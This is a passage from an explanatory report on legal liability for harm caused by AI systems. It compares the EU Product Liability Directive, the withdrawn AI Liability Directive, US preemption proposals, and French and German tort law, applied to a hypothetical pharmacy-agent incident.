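| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

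The last presumption is designed for cases like the patient's. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and a claimant would not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too hard. Some European courts normally require a high degree of probability to prove causation, so they might not accept an 83% chance that the missing confirmation step caused the wrong dose. Under the Directive, a "likely" causal link could be enough if the court accepted that leaving out the step made the agent defective.

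These presumptions apply only to defective product claims. In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who sue over fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty of care at issue.

Under the proposal, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and showed that the output had caused the damage. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

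If the customer had proved that the chain carelessly let its agent send unchecked accusations, the presumption would have linked that carelessness to the false message, even though nobody could trace how the model composed it. But the customer would still have needed a national rule that compensates for lost reputation, and the laboratory would have needed one for financial loss. The proposal was useful but modest, because it made up for missing evidence of causation without changing which harms could be compensated.

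In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. The Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they cause harm, had both become law in the meantime, and opponents doubted that businesses needed a third set of rules. The Commission was also promising companies simpler regulation.

The debate has since reopened. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new rules in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties in the European Parliament's centrist alliance disagree about whether to revive the withdrawn rules.

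### Whether the older torts survive

The Directive does not let countries make its product liability rules harsher or milder, except in the cases it specifies. But it preserves claims in contract and claims based on anything other than a defect, such as a company's carelessness. The reform has widened product liability without reducing the number of legal categories, so the European patient could plead several grounds for the same injury, much as an American claimant does.

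The AI LEAD Act would also add to existing law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would replace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections in line with its principles. A family like the Raines, with seven counts under state law, might then have as many as eleven. A legislature can avoid adding counts by leaving every tort in place and changing a single defence, as California did in AB 316, but then the differences between the torts remain.

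Congress could instead preempt state law, meaning displace it with federal law. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft that combined transparency and audit rules with federal preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Senate draft with the long list of harms would also preempt state AI regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

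One word can determine whether a clause like this also removes ordinary tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices barred an injured patient's tort claims, because a duty to take care is a requirement. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not bar such claims. A member of Congress who votes to stop states from regulating AI could therefore unknowingly vote to remove the pharmacy patient's negligence claim too.

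A model statute by Ball would create national rules for developers but avoid the ambiguity by expressly preserving general state laws, including the common law. A legislature could also remove tort claims deliberately. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses giving companies immunity if they accept measures such as independent audits. Victims would then lose their claims and need another source of compensation.

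The simpler problem for European victims is that their governments may adopt the Directive late. Austria's implementing bill had not reached parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. Under EU law, an individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has adopted it. An Austrian patient could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive, or sue the Austrian state for the delay, but both are harder than an ordinary claim against the manufacturer.

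### Countries that start from a general clause

France seems to have the simplest text. Article 1240 of its Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it, and article 1241 extends this to carelessness. The claimant has to prove fault, damage and a causal link, and there is no separate list of protected interests. In 1965 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, ordered a motorist who had caused an accident to pay Marseille's bus operator for fares lost in the resulting traffic jam. The laboratory could make a similar argument if its loss was certain and followed directly from the chain's carelessness.

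But French tort law no longer rests on a single clause. Another article of the Code makes people responsible for things in their custody. In 1930, in a case about a girl injured by a lorry, the Cour de cassation turned this provision into a general rule of strict liability. The rule plainly covers a robot, but lawyers disagree about whether a program with no physical form is a thing that someone can have in their custody.

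France has had a separate statute for road accidents since 1985. An injured pedestrian or passenger doesn't have to prove that a driver was careless, and normally loses compensation only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Even such fault doesn't defeat a claim by a child under 16 or a person over 70, unless they wanted to be hurt. If the Tesla crash had happened in France, the victims could have recovered compensation without anyone examining Autopilot, and the insurer could have argued with Tesla afterwards. The case would therefore have been simpler to decide in France than it was in Florida, because of the special statute rather than the general clause.

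Speech also has special rules. A press law from 1881 governs defamation and normally gives the victim only three months to sue. In 2000 the Cour de cassation held that victims can't avoid that law by relying on the general clause. If an AI search summary falsely stated that someone had committed a crime, that person would first have to work out which legal wrong the false statement was, as in California.

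France appears to have no leading judgment yet on harm from generative AI. The closest guide may be a June 2013 case about Google's search suggestions. When people typed the name of the company Lyonnaise de Garantie, Google suggested adding the French word for "crook". The Cour de cassation ruled for Google because an automatic process had produced the suggestion and Google had not intended to make the statement. So the problem of machine intent arose even in a country with a general clause.

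A month earlier, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered suggestions that linked a businessman to fraud and Scientology, and held that Google had to act once it knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights. This answer was more useful, although German law starts from a longer text. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights against intentional or careless injury, and other provisions cover breaches of protective statutes and deliberate harm that offends good morals. German courts have added a general right of personality, which the businessman relied on.

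German courts have also added a right to protect an established business, but only against interference aimed at the business. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory for production it lost when a digger cut a power cable. The pharmacy's laboratory would probably lose for the same reason. The customer could face a rule much like California's protection for messages between people with a common interest. The German Code limits liability for a false statement if the sender didn't know it was false and the recipient had a legitimate interest in it.

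Assuming that the chain was careless but nobody there knew of the danger, the likely results are these:

| Loss | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, $200,000 | Wins | Wins |
| Customer's reputation, $50,000 | Depends on whether the rules on defamation apply | May lose because the other pharmacy had an interest in the warning |
| Doctor's records system, $10,000 | Wins | Probably wins if the court treats damaged data as damaged property |
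| Laboratory's lost business, $90,000 | May win | Probably loses |

A group of scholars tried to combine the two approaches in the Principles of European Tort Law (2005), which no country has enacted. Their basic rule makes a person liable for damage if they were at fault, if they carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, or if their helper caused the damage in the course of the work. This closely resembles Sugarman's two grounds of liability. But the Principles also give the most protection to life, bodily integrity, dignity and liberty, and extensive protection to property, while purely financial interests may receive less.

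One provision fits the pharmacy incident well, although it was not written with modern AI in mind. It makes a business that uses helpers or technical equipment liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output, unless the business proves that it met the required standard of conduct. The patient would have to show that the chain's system fell below what people could reasonably expect, and the chain would then have to prove that it had been careful. The laboratory could also start from this provision, but the court would have to decide how much protection the laboratory's financial interests deserve.
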